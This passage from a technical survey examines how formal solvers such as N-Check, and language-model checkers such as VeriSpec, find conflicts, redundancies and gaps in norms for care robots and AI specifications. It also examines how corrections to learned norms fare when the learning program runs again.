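A difference tuple compares two actions at one moment, but a care robot may have to act within ten minutes of one event and refrain from acting for half an hour after another. *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (Feng, Townsend and colleagues, 2024) presents N-Check, a method that looks for defects in such norms. N-Check works on SLEEC rules that people wrote, so it is evidence about what a program can check in formal norms generally, not about learned ones.

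One example rule requires a robot to open the curtains within 30 minutes of a request, unless the user is undressed. The request and the opening are events, which happen at an instant. Whether the user is undressed is a measure, a value the robot can look up at any time. A rule can also have a fallback, introduced by "otherwise", which takes effect if the robot misses the first deadline. N-Check begins by turning exceptions into conditions, so the example rule then applies only to requests from users who are not undressed.

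N-Check then uses timelines. A timeline is a series of moments, each with its clock time, the events that occur and the value of every measure. A rule set permits every timeline that breaks none of its rules. Feng and colleagues define five defects by which timelines a rule set permits, and N-Check tests for each defect with a satisfiability solver, a program that finds a situation meeting a set of logical conditions or proves that none exists.

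| Defect | Example | What the solver looks for | Result that reveals the defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vacuous conflict: nobody can obey all the rules once this rule's trigger occurs | Open the curtains within 30 minutes of a request, but don't open them within 40 minutes of a request | A timeline that obeys every rule and contains the trigger | None exists |
| Situational conflict: the trigger makes it impossible to obey all the rules in some situations | A duty to open the curtains runs out while a ban on opening them is still in force | A timeline that has broken no rule so far, on which the trigger occurs but another rule already rules out the response | One exists |
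| Redundancy: the other rules already require what this one requires | "Open within 30 minutes of a request" adds nothing to "signal at once on a request" and "open within 20 minutes of the signal" | A timeline that obeys the other rules and breaks this one | None exists |
| Insufficiency: the rules permit something people want to prevent | "Open the curtains on request unless the user is undressed" doesn't forbid opening them on an undressed user | A timeline that obeys every rule and contains the unwanted behaviour | One exists |
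| Excessive restriction: the rules exclude something people want | A robot that must call support within 10 minutes of a fall, and leave within 15 minutes of calling, can't stay for 30 minutes after the fall | A timeline that obeys every rule and contains the wanted behaviour | None exists |

A program can look for conflicts and redundancy using only the rules. To test whether the rules are insufficient or too restrictive, it also needs people to say what they fear or want.

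The redundancy example shows why a program should check the whole set of rules at once. The rule about signalling and the rule about opening after the signal together make the 30-minute rule redundant, but neither does so alone. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) describes another tool, which compares rules two at a time and would miss this redundancy.

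To test for the vacuous conflict in the table, N-Check translates the rules into logic and adds a statement that the trigger occurs:

- For every request at a time t from a user who is not undressed, there is an opening at some time u with t ≤ u ≤ t + 30.
- For every request at a time t, there is no opening at any time u with t ≤ u ≤ t + 40.
- There is a request from a user who is not undressed.

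If that request comes at minute 0, the first statement requires an opening by minute 30, and the second rules out any opening until after minute 40. The same argument applies whenever the request comes, so the solver can prove, without checking timelines one by one, that none satisfies all three statements.

The order of the tests also matters, because a conflict can make the other tests misleading. Feng, Marsso and colleagues (2024), in *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models*, give an example with two rules, "when A then B" and "when A then not B within 10 minutes". Together they permit no timeline in which A happens. Any third rule that begins "when A" then appears redundant, because no permitted timeline can break it. A test for unwanted behaviour that begins with A also finds nothing, so people may think the rules prevent that behaviour. Feng and colleagues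 therefore recommend resolving conflicts first, then looking for insufficiency and excessive restriction, and checking for redundancy last.

Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2023), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, prove that deciding whether a set of SLEEC rules implies a given obligation is coNP-complete, which means that no known method is guaranteed to be fast on every set of rules. This is true even when the rules have no deadlines and each condition and response is a single fact. However, N-Check took less than a minute on each of the nine systems in its evaluation.

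### A 30-minute ban and a 40-minute duty

Feng, Townsend and colleagues work through an example of a situational conflict. One rule requires the robot to open the curtains within 40 minutes of calling for support. Another, somewhat artificial, rule forbids it to open them for 30 minutes after a request from a user who is not undressed. If only one of these events occurs, the robot can comply.

Suppose the robot calls for support at minute 0 and hasn't opened the curtains by minute 10, when the user asks for them to be open. The robot has broken no rule so far, since it has until minute 40 to open them. But the request starts a ban that also lasts until minute 40. The ban covers all the time that was left for the duty, so the robot will have to break one rule or the other.

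If the request had come at minute 9, the ban would have ended at minute 39, leaving one minute to open the curtains. A robot that always opened them within ten minutes of calling for support would never encounter the conflict, so someone who tested the rules on such a robot might never notice it.

A complete test would check for any situation from which every possible continuation breaks a rule. This is hard to express as a single solver query, so N-Check uses a simpler test based on blocked obligations. A ban blocks a duty if it applies to the same action, lasts at least until the duty's deadline, and leaves the robot no fallback. In the example, the duty's deadline and the end of the ban are both at minute 40, so the ban blocks the duty. N-Check uses the solver to search for a timeline on which a rule's trigger occurs while its response is blocked.

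The test is sound, meaning that every conflict it reports really does follow from the rules as written. But it misses some conflicts that depend on what the robot will have to do later. Here is an example, adapted from one in the paper, with four rules:

- Open the curtains within 5 minutes of a call for help.
- Don't open the curtains for 4 minutes after starting to dress the user.
- Start dressing the user within 3 minutes of a request.
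- Don't start dressing the user within 1 minute of a call for help.

Suppose the robot started dressing the user a minute ago, and a call for help and a new request for dressing arrive together at minute 0. The current ban on opening the curtains ends at minute 3. The robot must start dressing the user again after minute 1 and no later than minute 3, which extends the ban beyond minute 5, so it can't open the curtains by the minute 5 deadline. N-Check doesn't count the duty as blocked, because the only ban in force when the call arrives ends two minutes before the deadline.

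### Turning a proof into a diagnosis

"No timeline exists" is little help to an ethicist who has to correct the rules. N-Check therefore uses the solver's proof to find the clauses responsible. Suppose one rule says to call for help within 10 minutes of a fall, and another says to call within 20 minutes of a fall at night. To find out whether the second is redundant, N-Check asks for a timeline that obeys the first and breaks the second. The proof that there is none goes roughly like this:

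1. Someone falls at night, at time t, and every call for help comes after t + 20.
2. By the first rule, there is a call at some time u, no later than t + 10.
3. By step 1, u is later than t + 20.
4. No time is both earlier than t + 10 and later than t + 20, so the timeline can't exist.

Each step in the solver's proof records which earlier steps it relies on. N-Check removes unneeded steps, then works back from the contradiction to the parts of the rules that produced it. These parts can be triggers, conditions, responses or deadlines. In this example, they are the fall, the call and the two deadlines, so N-Check shows the user both rules with these parts highlighted. It doesn't highlight "at night" because the proof never uses it, so the user can see that the second rule would be redundant at any time of day.

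For a situational conflict, the solver first finds a timeline that leads to it. N-Check adds that timeline to the rules as a fact and runs the solver again to prove that nobody can then obey all the rules. It shows the user the timeline and the clauses that clash. Insufficiency involves no proof of impossibility to analyse, so N-Check shows only a timeline on which the unwanted behaviour occurs.

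Even a correct diagnosis can be hard to use if it contains too much information. The first version of the tool printed every measure's value at every moment. A later version, which Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues (2025) describe in *LEGOS-SLEEC*, shows only the measures in the triggers and exceptions of the conflicting rules. In one system, this reduced the measures in a diagnosis from 21 to 3.

### The dispute over "unless"

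N-Check replaces exceptions with conditions before it tests anything, so its results depend on what "unless" means. Troquard and colleagues follow the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, who interpreted "A unless B" as "if not B, then A", which implies nothing about what happens when B is true. They argue that "open the curtains unless the user is undressed" therefore doesn't forbid opening them on an undressed user, though many people would think it does.

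Their argument uses a test from the philosopher Paul Grice. If a sentence only suggests something, a speaker can cancel the suggestion without contradiction. Someone can say that Ana will attend a meeting unless she is in Rome, and then add that she might join remotely from there. So the original sentence didn't strictly mean that she would miss the meeting if she was in Rome. To forbid something in an exceptional case, a SLEEC rule has to add "in which case" and state the prohibition. The full curtain rule has three parts:

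- If the user asks and is dressed, open the curtains.
- If the user asks, is undressed and is not highly distressed, leave the curtains closed and explain why.
- If the user asks, is undressed and is highly distressed, open the curtains.

Inverardi, who co-wrote that analysis, has since argued for a different notation. In *Fuzzy Representation of Norms*, Assadi and Inverardi (2026) object that Quine's reading of "unless" as "or" causes trouble when a rule has several exceptions. If a duty A has exceptions B and C, "A or B or C" means that either exception lifts the duty, while "(A or B) and (A or C)" means that only both together lift it. Assadi and Inverardi recommend replacing "unless" with an explicit series of "if", "else if" and "else".

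The change makes no logical difference, with one exception. Troquard and colleagues already define "A unless B, in which case C" as "if B then C, and if not B then A". Under both versions of the curtain rule, the robot opens the curtains in the same situations, although Assadi and Inverardi's version omits the duty to explain. Assadi and Inverardi's general template is also faulty, because it tests the rule's original condition first and considers the exceptions only if that condition is false. Taken literally, it would make the robot open the curtains on every request without checking whether the user was undressed. Their curtain example avoids this because it begins with "if the user is dressed".

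The disagreement matters more when one exception follows another. In N-Check, the last exception that applies overrides everything before it. Troquard and colleagues treat each new exception as an exception to the previous one, though they mention that the other grouping is possible. The choice makes a difference for a rule that Feng, Marsso and colleagues give for DAISY, a system that guides patients through triage in an emergency department. The rule forbids examining patients of a certain religion unless the user directs otherwise, unless there is a medical emergency.

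Suppose a patient arrives unconscious in a medical emergency and gives no directions. On N-Check's reading, the emergency lifts the ban. In Troquard and colleagues' pattern, the emergency matters only if the user has directed otherwise, so DAISY still must not examine the patient. A solver could find either version free of conflicts. A doctor who approved the English sentence would have no reason to suspect the second meaning. Writing the rule with "if" and "else" would force the writer to choose which exception comes first, though it wouldn't determine which one should.

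*A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* (2026) objects more generally that the ordinary "if … then" of logic is inadequate for conditional norms. One well-known problem is that logic counts "if A then B" as true whenever A is false, so every norm about undressed users, however absurd, would be true of a user who was dressed. The paper's method instead keeps a separate list of conditional norms chosen by the designer, and derives an obligation from a norm only when its condition holds. The problem is less serious for N-Check, which checks only whether a timeline breaks a norm, not whether the norm is true.

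### Conflicts hidden by the vocabulary

A solver attaches no meaning to the words in a rule. Feng, Marsso and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that, when its battery is low, must both mute notifications and send the user a warning. A person can see the conflict, but a solver treats "mute notifications" and "send a warning" as unrelated events that can happen together. Troquard and colleagues likewise use separate symbols for the duty to open the curtains and the duty not to. Unless someone adds that the robot can't do both, a solver will accept a situation in which the robot has both duties.

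Feng, Marsso and colleagues ask a language model to supply the missing connections, for example that one event contradicts another or always happens before it. GPT-4 identified the conflict between muting and warning. It also tended to suggest connections that didn't exist, so a program removes suggestions that contradict each other, and people review the rest before the solver uses them. This lets the solver detect more conflicts, but the result depends on people noticing wrong connections as well as wrong rules.

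Sometimes the vocabulary lacks a word for the fact that matters. Calinescu and colleagues discuss a home-care robot that must call emergency support when it finds someone on the floor, unless the person doesn't assent. An unconscious person can't assent, so the rule prevents the robot from calling support when someone urgently needs it. To correct the rule, the designers had to add a measure of whether the person was responsive and give the robot a way to find out, such as asking "Are you okay?" The asthma rule had a similar gap, since the data contained no feature for the treatment patients received later.

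The meaning of a word in the rules can also depend on a decision that the solver never checks. Assadi and Inverardi calculate a score for how distressed a user is from age, blood pressure, heart rate and body temperature. Their robot opens the curtains while the user is undressed if the score is above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the rules contain only the term "highly distressed", a consistency check gives the same result whether the threshold is 0.6 or 0.1.

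### Consistent rules can still be wrong

If a robot's only rules were to open the curtains whenever the user was undressed and to keep them closed at all other times, the rules would never conflict, but the user would lose privacy. A test for insufficiency could reveal this only if somebody had listed the loss of privacy as something to prevent. Calinescu and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to tell when a set of rules and exceptions is sufficient, and they call for formal criteria for when to stop adding to it. They cite Alan Turing's view that no set of rules can cover every conceivable circumstance.

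A solver also can't determine which rule people should change. The same home-care robot must call emergency support within two minutes of a smoke alarm. If someone is on the floor and doesn't agree to a call, the robot must not call for four minutes according to the printed rule, or three according to the accompanying explanation. With the four-minute ban, the rules conflict if the alarm sounds within two minutes of the fall. Calinescu and colleagues suggest shortening the ban to one minute. Allowing the robot five minutes to respond to the smoke alarm would also remove the conflict, and either change would pass the solver's check.

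## What do conflict checks find in real rule sets, and do people resolve it?

A solver can prove that norms conflict, but people have to decide which one should take priority. Researchers have run conflict checks on norms that experts wrote for robots and other systems, on privacy norms drawn from a survey, and on the English rules that OpenAI publishes for its models. They have much less evidence about what people do with the results.

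### Nine systems and 233 hand-written norms

Feng and colleagues tried N-Check on nine systems, from an early design for a forest-protection agent to a home-care robot already in use. An ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher, a psychologist, a safety analyst and three engineers wrote the norms as SLEEC rules, in teams of two to five per system. Each team met to review its rules by hand and agree on them before N-Check's developers ran the tool and went through the results with the team.

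| System | Rules | Exceptions | Situational conflicts | Missing rules | Rules added in repair | Rules deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home-care robot | 39 | 8 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Forest protection | 15 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Car that makes way for emergency vehicles | 19 | 20 | 4 | 9 | 20 | 1 |
| Body sensors for patients | 29 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Dressing robot | 31 | 39 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
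| Factory robot | 20 | 8 | 0 | 6 | 7 | 1 |
| Emergency-department triage | 26 | 20 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Checker of data-processing agreements | 26 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Driver-attention monitor | 28 | 3 | 8 | 4 | 6 | 2 |

N-Check found 20 situational conflicts, eight redundant rules and two excessive restrictions. It also found 38 cases in which the rules permitted something people wanted to prevent, which the table lists as missing rules. Every system had at least one of these.

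N-Check found no vacuous conflicts, in which a rule's trigger alone makes it impossible to obey all the rules. Feng and colleagues think the manual review had removed them. That is plausible, because such a conflict arises every time the trigger occurs, so anyone who imagines the trigger may notice the conflict. But nobody counted the conflicts before the review, so there may have been none to remove. The conflicts N-Check did find were harder to imagine, because each involved two or three rules and depended on particular values of two or three measures, out of 20 to 33.

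The number of rules and exceptions did not reliably predict the number of conflicts. The driver-attention monitor had 28 rules, three exceptions and eight conflicts, while the dressing robot had 31 rules, 39 exceptions and one conflict. The dressing robot's team may have already used exceptions to resolve the conflicts they foresaw, but nine systems are too few to tell.

The teams dismissed six of the 74 warnings as spurious. All six were about missing rules and arose because the teams had described the unwanted behaviour too generally. The teams accepted all 30 warnings about conflicts, redundancy and excessive restriction. Some of the genuine warnings took long discussion. One team, for example, had to decide whether it was bad for patients to be able to disconnect the sensors tracking their health.

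The people who wrote the norms and judged the warnings were co-authors of the paper, although they worked separately from those who built N-Check. No control group searched for defects without the tool, so nobody knows how many of the 20 conflicts a second manual review would have found. The teams said they would rather have skipped the manual review, which would have saved them at least ten hours.

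### Repairs made the rule sets longer

The teams repaired the defects in the same sessions. Of their 87 changes to rules, 52 (60%) were additions, 20 (23%) refinements, nine (10%) deletions and six (7%) merges. They also added 15 events or measures, so some repairs needed new vocabulary. They set one problem aside as too complex. The paper lists 68 genuine defects among its findings but only 63 in its account of the repairs, so a few may have gone unrepaired.

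Most defects were gaps, so most changes were additions. When rules were redundant, the teams confirmed that the repetition wasn't deliberate, then usually merged, deleted or refined something. When rules conflicted, they discussed which response should have priority, then merged or refined the rules and definitions involved.

Altogether, the rule sets grew by about a sixth. The rules for the car that makes way for emergency vehicles doubled from 19 to 38, which raised the number of pairs of rules from 171 to 703. Each rule added to fill a gap gives the next reviewer more to read and can conflict with any existing rule. The repair figures only count changes, so they don't show whether the longer sets passed a second check.

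### Privacy norms decided by a vote

The closest evidence about learned norms comes from *Crowdsourced, Actionable and Verifiable Contextual Informational Norms* (Shvartzshnaider, Tong and colleagues, 2016), which derived privacy norms from people's judgments. It used contextual integrity, the theory that privacy depends on whether information flows in a way that suits the setting. Each norm specifies a sender, a recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information and a condition. One example allows a professor to share a student's grade with the student's teaching assistant if the assistant keeps it confidential.

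For a university setting, the possible combinations gave about 28,000 questions. The researchers removed those that made little sense, which left 1,411. They recruited 451 current or recent students in the United States, who each answered 88 or 89 questions, so that about 30 people judged each norm. A norm counted as approved if more than half of those asked said yes. By that standard, people approved 315 of the 1,411 norms.

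The researchers encoded the approved norms as logical rules and used an automated theorem prover to check whether these rules excluded each of the 1,096 others. The rules excluded all of them if nobody could hold two roles at once. The researchers then added facts about universities, for instance that a teaching assistant may also be a student and that a department chair is always a professor. With these facts included, the rules failed to exclude 138 of the 1,096, or 13%. For example, people approved of a professor sharing a student's test result with a teaching assistant, but not with other students. If the assistant is also a student, the approved norm allows the professor to share the result with another student.

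The votes were the same in both tests, so the difference in the number of conflicts came from the role descriptions the researchers gave the prover. The conflicts may not reflect any disagreement among the students. Someone who objected to telling "other students" was probably not thinking of teaching assistants. A designer could restrict the approved norm to assistants who aren't taking the same class, or decide that an assistant's job takes priority. Shvartzshnaider and colleagues say that refining the rules or the role descriptions would help, but they left repairs for other work.

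They also tested whether the norms were transitive, meaning that if A may tell B something and B may tell C, then A may tell C directly. They found 59 violations using only the 115 norms that at least two-thirds of people had approved. In one, a teaching assistant may tell a professor about a struggling student's attendance, and the professor may tell the department chair, but only 17% of people approved of the assistant telling the chair directly. The researchers take this as a hint that the approved norms let information travel further than people expect. But people might also want the professor to decide whether the chair needs to know, in which case the test is too strict.

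Unlike GenEth's principles, the survey norms each record the vote on a single question, and the program doesn't generalise from them to other questions. A learner that did generalise would permit or forbid many flows that nobody had voted on, which would probably create more opportunities for conflicts.

### Contradictions in OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI's Model Spec is a long document, written by people in English, that describes how the company's models should behave. *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) searched the August 2026 version for contradictions with a method called VeriSpec. The method uses a language model to do the checking instead of translating the document into logic, because a translation tends to lose the differences between "may", "should" and "must", and between a default and a firm rule.

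An AI agent first divided the document into 405 rules, each with its condition, the behaviour it calls for, and any examples or exceptions that affect its meaning. Comparing every pair would have taken more than 80,000 checks, so the researchers sorted the rules by topic into 32 groups of 5 to 26. Each group contained only rules with the same level of authority, because higher-level rules in the document override lower ones. Claude Opus 5 searched every group five times. To report a contradiction, it had to describe a concrete situation, argue that no response could satisfy both rules, and explain why the surrounding text didn't resolve the conflict.

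This produced 13 candidates, and two reviewers confirmed five of them:

- A user asks for comments on some code and wants only the code back, but the code contains a syntax error. One rule forbids changes the user didn't ask for, and another says that code should run.
- A local law requires the model to omit something and forbids it to admit the omission. One rule requires it to obey the law, and another to tell the user what it left out.
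- A user wants a fictional monologue in favour of slavery. One rule requires a clear statement that slavery is wrong, and another tells the model not to impose a point of view on creative work.
- A developer wants a bare translation of "Canberra is the capital of New Zealand" for an automated system. One rule forbids comments, and another says to point out false premises.
- A parent who has described putting a child at risk asks to hear that she isn't a bad mother. One rule allows polite reassurance, and another forbids flattery.

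The case of the parent is weaker than the others. One rule permits the reassurance and the other forbids it, so a model can obey both by declining to flatter her. Xie and colleagues define an inconsistency as a situation in which no response obeys both rules. By that definition, only four of the 13 candidates clearly qualify.

Even with all five, 62% of VeriSpec's reports were false alarms, compared with 8% of N-Check's. When the same language model didn't have to describe a situation and argue each step, it reported 221 contradictions, and the reviewers confirmed only three. In most of the others, an exception or example elsewhere in the document resolved the problem, or one response could satisfy both rules. A solver doesn't leave out an exception like this, because the exception is part of the formula it checks.

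This comparison is slightly biased in the solver's favour because N-Check's teams had already done the difficult work of stating every exception in a formal language. If they had stated one wrongly, the solver would have analysed the wrong rule without warning. VeriSpec can start from a document as written. Two people can also check 13 reports with little effort, even if most are wrong. A more serious limit is that VeriSpec compares only rules in the same group, so nobody knows how many contradictions it missed.

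Researchers can also look for conflicts in the document by watching how models behave. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, generated more than 300,000 requests that force a choice between two values, such as doing as a user asks and giving honest business advice. All five OpenAI models they tested failed to comply clearly with the Model Spec on 1.1% of a random sample of requests. The figure was 5.1% among requests on which those models disagreed strongly with one another, and Zhang and colleagues traced some of these failures to contradictory or ambiguous principles. But the three language models that judged compliance agreed with each other only about 70% of the time. Xie and colleagues add that models may disagree because of their training, and that this method will miss a contradiction if every model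 settles it the same way.

Xie and colleagues sent all five cases to the Model Spec's developers, who responded positively and began internal discussions. The paper doesn't report any change to the text.

### Tools that explain a conflict

People need to understand a conflict to resolve it, but the output of a formal checker can be close to unreadable. For two rules about calling emergency support after a fall, one checker prints the name of the event, two readings of the emergency level and a row of "tocks", each standing for a unit of time. In *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs*, Kleijwegt, Getir Yaman and Calinescu (2025) pass this output and the rules to a language model, which describes the situation in ordinary English, names the rules that clash and suggests two repairs.

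Two small groups, with members from fields such as law, ethics and psychology, tried the tool on rule sets in which the researchers had planted errors. Each group worked on one set with the language model's help and then on another without it, for up to 25 minutes per set. With help, both groups fixed all four faulty rules, one in 12.5 minutes and the other in 25. Without help, each group had fixed two of the four when time ran out.

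The difference is large, and practice should have made the second, unaided task easier. But there were only two groups, and they may have been tired by the second task. A repair also counted as successful once the checker found no more errors, which is what the tool's suggested repairs were designed to achieve. The result shows that people reached a consistent rule set faster with the tool, but not that they chose better norms or thought about the choice. Kleijwegt and colleagues also report that participants had some trouble with the rule syntax.

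Kolyakov and colleagues compared N-Check's original diagnoses with their own shorter ones, which leave out irrelevant measures. A philosopher, a software engineer, a psychologist and a doctor each used both versions, on different systems. All four worked faster with the new version, taking about 40% less time on average to resolve a conflict and half as long to deal with a missing rule. Some of the gain came from a new editor with autocomplete. To help with missing rules, the new version lists existing rules that mention the same events. The list was useful when it had three rules, but with nine it was not much better than reading the whole set.

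None of these explanations includes the reason a rule exists. In *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems*, Silva Junior, Marsso and colleagues (2026) try to preserve that reason by linking each rule to a goal and each ethical goal to a value, such as autonomy. They tested the method on the body-sensor system with two specialists in software requirements and the system's engineer. The checker found that two rules conflict when a patient cuts back their consent to monitoring while the system is tracking them outdoors. One rule requires the tracking to proceed, and the other forbids it.

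The engineer explained that switching off the sensors would compromise the system. The three participants agreed to anonymize the data and change how the system transmits it, and they removed the requirement that restricted outdoor tracking after a change of consent. The new policy avoids the conflict but lets the sensors keep collecting data from a patient who has asked for less monitoring. No patient, ethicist or lawyer took part in that decision, although everyone had seen from the links that the patient's autonomy was at stake.

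Calinescu and colleagues recommend resolving such problems together with the people they affect. They add that the right response may be to change what a machine can do, or not to build it at all. For the body sensors, that could mean designing hardware that can safely stop recording, since editing the rules would not give the sensors that ability.

### When nobody wrote the rules

A solver works the same way whether a person or a program produced the rules, so conflict detection should also work on learned norms. It is more doubtful that people could resolve what the solver finds. N-Check's teams had written their rules themselves, so they could quickly confirm that none of the eight redundancies was intentional, but a rule induced by a program has no author who remembers what was intended.

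GenEth's links between disjuncts and cases partly replace that memory. If two disjuncts conflict, an ethicist can look up the cases behind each and ask which verdict matters more. But the cases explain only the conditions a disjunct contains, so they don't explain why the first driving disjunct has no bound on harm. The privacy survey preserves even less, since it records that 17% of people approved of a teaching assistant going straight to the department chair, but not why the rest didn't.

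More than half of the defects in N-Check's evaluation were missing rules, which the tool could find only because people had described what they feared. Finding missing rules in a set of learned norms also requires people to describe what they fear.

Fixing a rule set by adding rules may eventually make it too long for its readers to follow. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (Berlin and Swanda, 2026) describes English rule documents that tell people or language models how to classify harmful conversations. When models disagree about a conversation, an AI system finds the unclear passage and drafts a new ruling, which a person accepts, changes or rejects. The document on harassment now has more than 300 lines.

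Berlin and Swanda had people and language models apply these documents to 392 test conversations. On non-violent crime, three people failed to agree on 301 conversations per thousand, compared with 84 for three models. The people often reacted to alarming content, such as a death threat with no identifiable target, without working through the written steps. Document length can't fully explain the gap, because on harassment the people agreed almost as often as the models (43 disagreements per thousand against 38). Non-violent crime is a much broader category, covering everything from copyright to drugs. Agreement among models doesn't prove that their answers are right. Berlin and Swanda no longer expect a person to check the whole document. Instead, software looks for contradictions across hundreds of lines, and the person judges one proposed change at a time.

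## What happens to a correction when the learner runs again?

Corrections to a learned rule set are less stable than corrections to a hand-written one, which stay until somebody changes them. The learning program runs again whenever cases, features or rules change, and it may produce different rules.

The first disjunct of the driving principle is a good test because its fault is clear. It makes staying in lane preferable no matter how much worse that is at preventing harm. An ethicist could edit the disjunct's text, add a case that shows the fault, or restrict what the learner may write. One way to compare these corrections is to count the difference tuples, out of 18,225 possible, for which the principle makes each action preferable to the other. For the published principle, the count was 12,995. The new counts below are original calculations from the bounds that Anderson and Anderson print.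 They assume that relearning leaves the other four disjuncts unchanged, although a real run might change them too.

### Editing the text

The obvious edit is to add a condition, so that disjunct 1 reads:

lane ≥ 1 and harm ≥ 0

Staying in lane then no longer counts as preferable if it does worse at preventing harm, so swerving to avoid the pedestrian is strictly better. The principle becomes false of 1,520 more tuples. Each also settles the verdict for its reverse, so the count falls by 3,040 to 9,955.

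GenEth has no command for making this edit, but suppose an ethicist changed the stored principle directly. GenEth records people's judgments only as cases, so the edit would be lost as soon as somebody entered another case, even an unrelated one. At the next run the harm bound would start at −4 again, and none of the six cases requires GenEth to raise it in disjunct 1, so the program would write "lane ≥ 1" again.

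### Adding a case

The ethicist could instead enter the pedestrian case as Case 7, with the verdict that the car should swerve. The scores are the same as before. In the usual order of collision, lane, autonomy, speed and harm, the positive case is (0, −2, 0, 0, 4) and the negative case is (0, 2, 0, 0, −4).

Disjunct 1 wrongly covers the negative case, so GenEth has to raise one of its bounds. But the disjunct must still cover Case 2, the weaving driver, whose tuple is (0, 2, −2, 0, 0). The two tuples are equal on collision, lane and speed, and Case 2 is lower on autonomy, so a higher bound on any of those duties would exclude Case 2 as well or fail to exclude the new negative case. Only harm can separate them. GenEth raises the harm bound from −4 and stops as soon as the negative case is out, which gives:

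lane ≥ 1 and harm ≥ −3

This correction excludes only the largest possible difference in harm. The principle becomes false for 450 more tuples, and the count falls from 12,995 to 12,095. If swerving scored 1 on harm instead of 2, perhaps because it might injure a passenger, the difference would be −3 and the two actions would tie again. The correction also fails in the earlier choice among drifting into the pedestrian, swerving and braking. Drifting scores exactly 3 worse than swerving on harm, so the two still tie, and a sorting program could still leave drifting at the top of its list.

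A less dramatic case would work better. Suppose a driver moves over the lane marking to give a cyclist more room, and the verdict is that the car should not take control. Taking control scores 1 on lane, −1 on autonomy and 0 on harm, and leaving the driver in charge scores −1, 1 and 1. The negative case is (0, 2, −2, 0, −1), which differs from Case 2 by one point on harm. To exclude the negative case and keep Case 2, GenEth has to set the bound at harm ≥ 0. This is the same bound the text edit was meant to add, but it now survives relearning because a case requires it.

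The most useful corrective case is therefore one that barely differs from a case the rule gets right. An ethicist trying to show why cars must sometimes leave their lane would probably think first of the case with the pedestrian, which gives a weaker correction.

Cases still have an advantage over edits because people find them easier to supply. *The Next Generation of Medical Decision Support* reports that experts find it easier to explain why one example belongs to a diagnostic class than to describe the whole class. An ethicist may likewise be sure about the cyclist case but unable to say how heavily to weigh harm against lane-keeping.

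### Imposing a constraint

The ethicist could also forbid GenEth to write disjuncts that accept an action that does worse at preventing harm, so every disjunct would need a harm bound of at least 0. All six original cases still fit, and so do the pedestrian and cyclist cases. The count falls to 1,435. The constraint still holds when GenEth runs again because it applies to everything the program may write.

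| Correction | Disjunct 1 afterwards | Tuples true in both directions | Survives relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | lane ≥ 1 | 12,995 | |
| Text edit | lane ≥ 1 and harm ≥ 0 | 9,955 | No |
| Pedestrian case | lane ≥ 1 and harm ≥ −3 | 12,095 | Yes |
| Cyclist case | lane ≥ 1 and harm ≥ 0 | 9,955 | Yes |
| Constraint on every disjunct | lane ≥ 1 and harm ≥ 0 | 1,435 | Yes |

The result with the fewest ties is not necessarily the best. The constraint removes so many ties because any difference in harm, however small, now outranks everything else. For example, a car would have to wreck a row of parked vehicles to spare its passenger a bruise. Harm alone decides 16,200 of the 18,225 tuples.

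No ethicist has judged that claim. In the six cases, harm is weighed only against the speed limit and the driver's autonomy, and the smallest difference in harm is 2. The cases are consistent with giving harm absolute priority, but also with a principle that ignores trivial harms. Someone who imposed the constraint to save pedestrians would also have decided thousands of other questions without examining them.

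The constraint also fails to fix 78 of the 158 ties in which one action does better on at least one duty and worse on none, including the tie between hitting a parked car and avoiding it.

### Starting from the current rules

GenEth starts from nothing, but a learner can also start from an existing rule set and repair it with examples, as programs in the field of theory revision do. Koppel, Feldman and Segre, in *Bias-Driven Revision of Logical Domain Theories*, describe the ideal result as a rule set that fits the examples and stays as faithful as possible to the original. Their program can add or delete whole rules, or conditions within a rule. If a person edits the rules, the next run starts from the edited version, and the edit stays unless the program changes it to fit the examples.

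Several different repairs may fit the same examples. To choose among them, Koppel and colleagues give each part of the rule set a probability of being sound, which an expert can supply. The program then looks for the most probable set of repairs. Suppose an ethicist is 99% sure of the new harm condition and 60% sure of another, and changing either one would make a new case fit. The program should change the one the ethicist is less sure of. This depends on the ethicist knowing how much to trust each rule, and in the capture-the-flag experiment the people most familiar with formal methods were just as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

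In *Normative Design using Inductive Learning* (2011), Corapi, Russo and colleagues applied theory revision to norms people had written for a file-sharing network. Members must share a block of a file between downloads, but VIPs may download freely. The designer divides the rules into a fixed part and a revisable part, then describes a sequence of events and the outcome the rules should give. If the rules give a different outcome, the program looks for a revision with the fewest operations.

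The program treats revision as an ordinary ILP problem:

1. It attaches a switch to every condition in the revisable rules. Turning the switch on deletes the condition.
2. It adds an empty exception to every revisable rule.
3. It learns which switches to turn on, what to write in the exceptions and whether to add new rules.
4. It translates the result back into normal rules.

In the example, the designer's rules contained two mistakes. One rule withdrew a member's permission to download after each download, even if the member was a VIP. Another had a mistyped variable, so a download counted only if a member downloaded from themselves. The designer described six downloads, only the last of which should violate the rules.

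The program correctly added the exception "not isVIP" to the first rule. It also wrongly deleted the mistyped condition from the second, so every member then counted as downloading any block that somebody held. The revision still satisfied everything the designer had asked for. The fault appeared in the list of violations that the revised rules implied, because the list included unwanted violations at every moment.

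The designer then specified that no other violations should occur. In the next round the program restored the condition with the correct variable and added a rule defining misuse, which the new description also mentioned. A revision can therefore be bad even if it changes very little, and the designer needed to see its consequences as well as its text. This was a worked example, and Corapi and colleagues didn't test whether other designers would notice the fault.

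### Keeping some rules fixed

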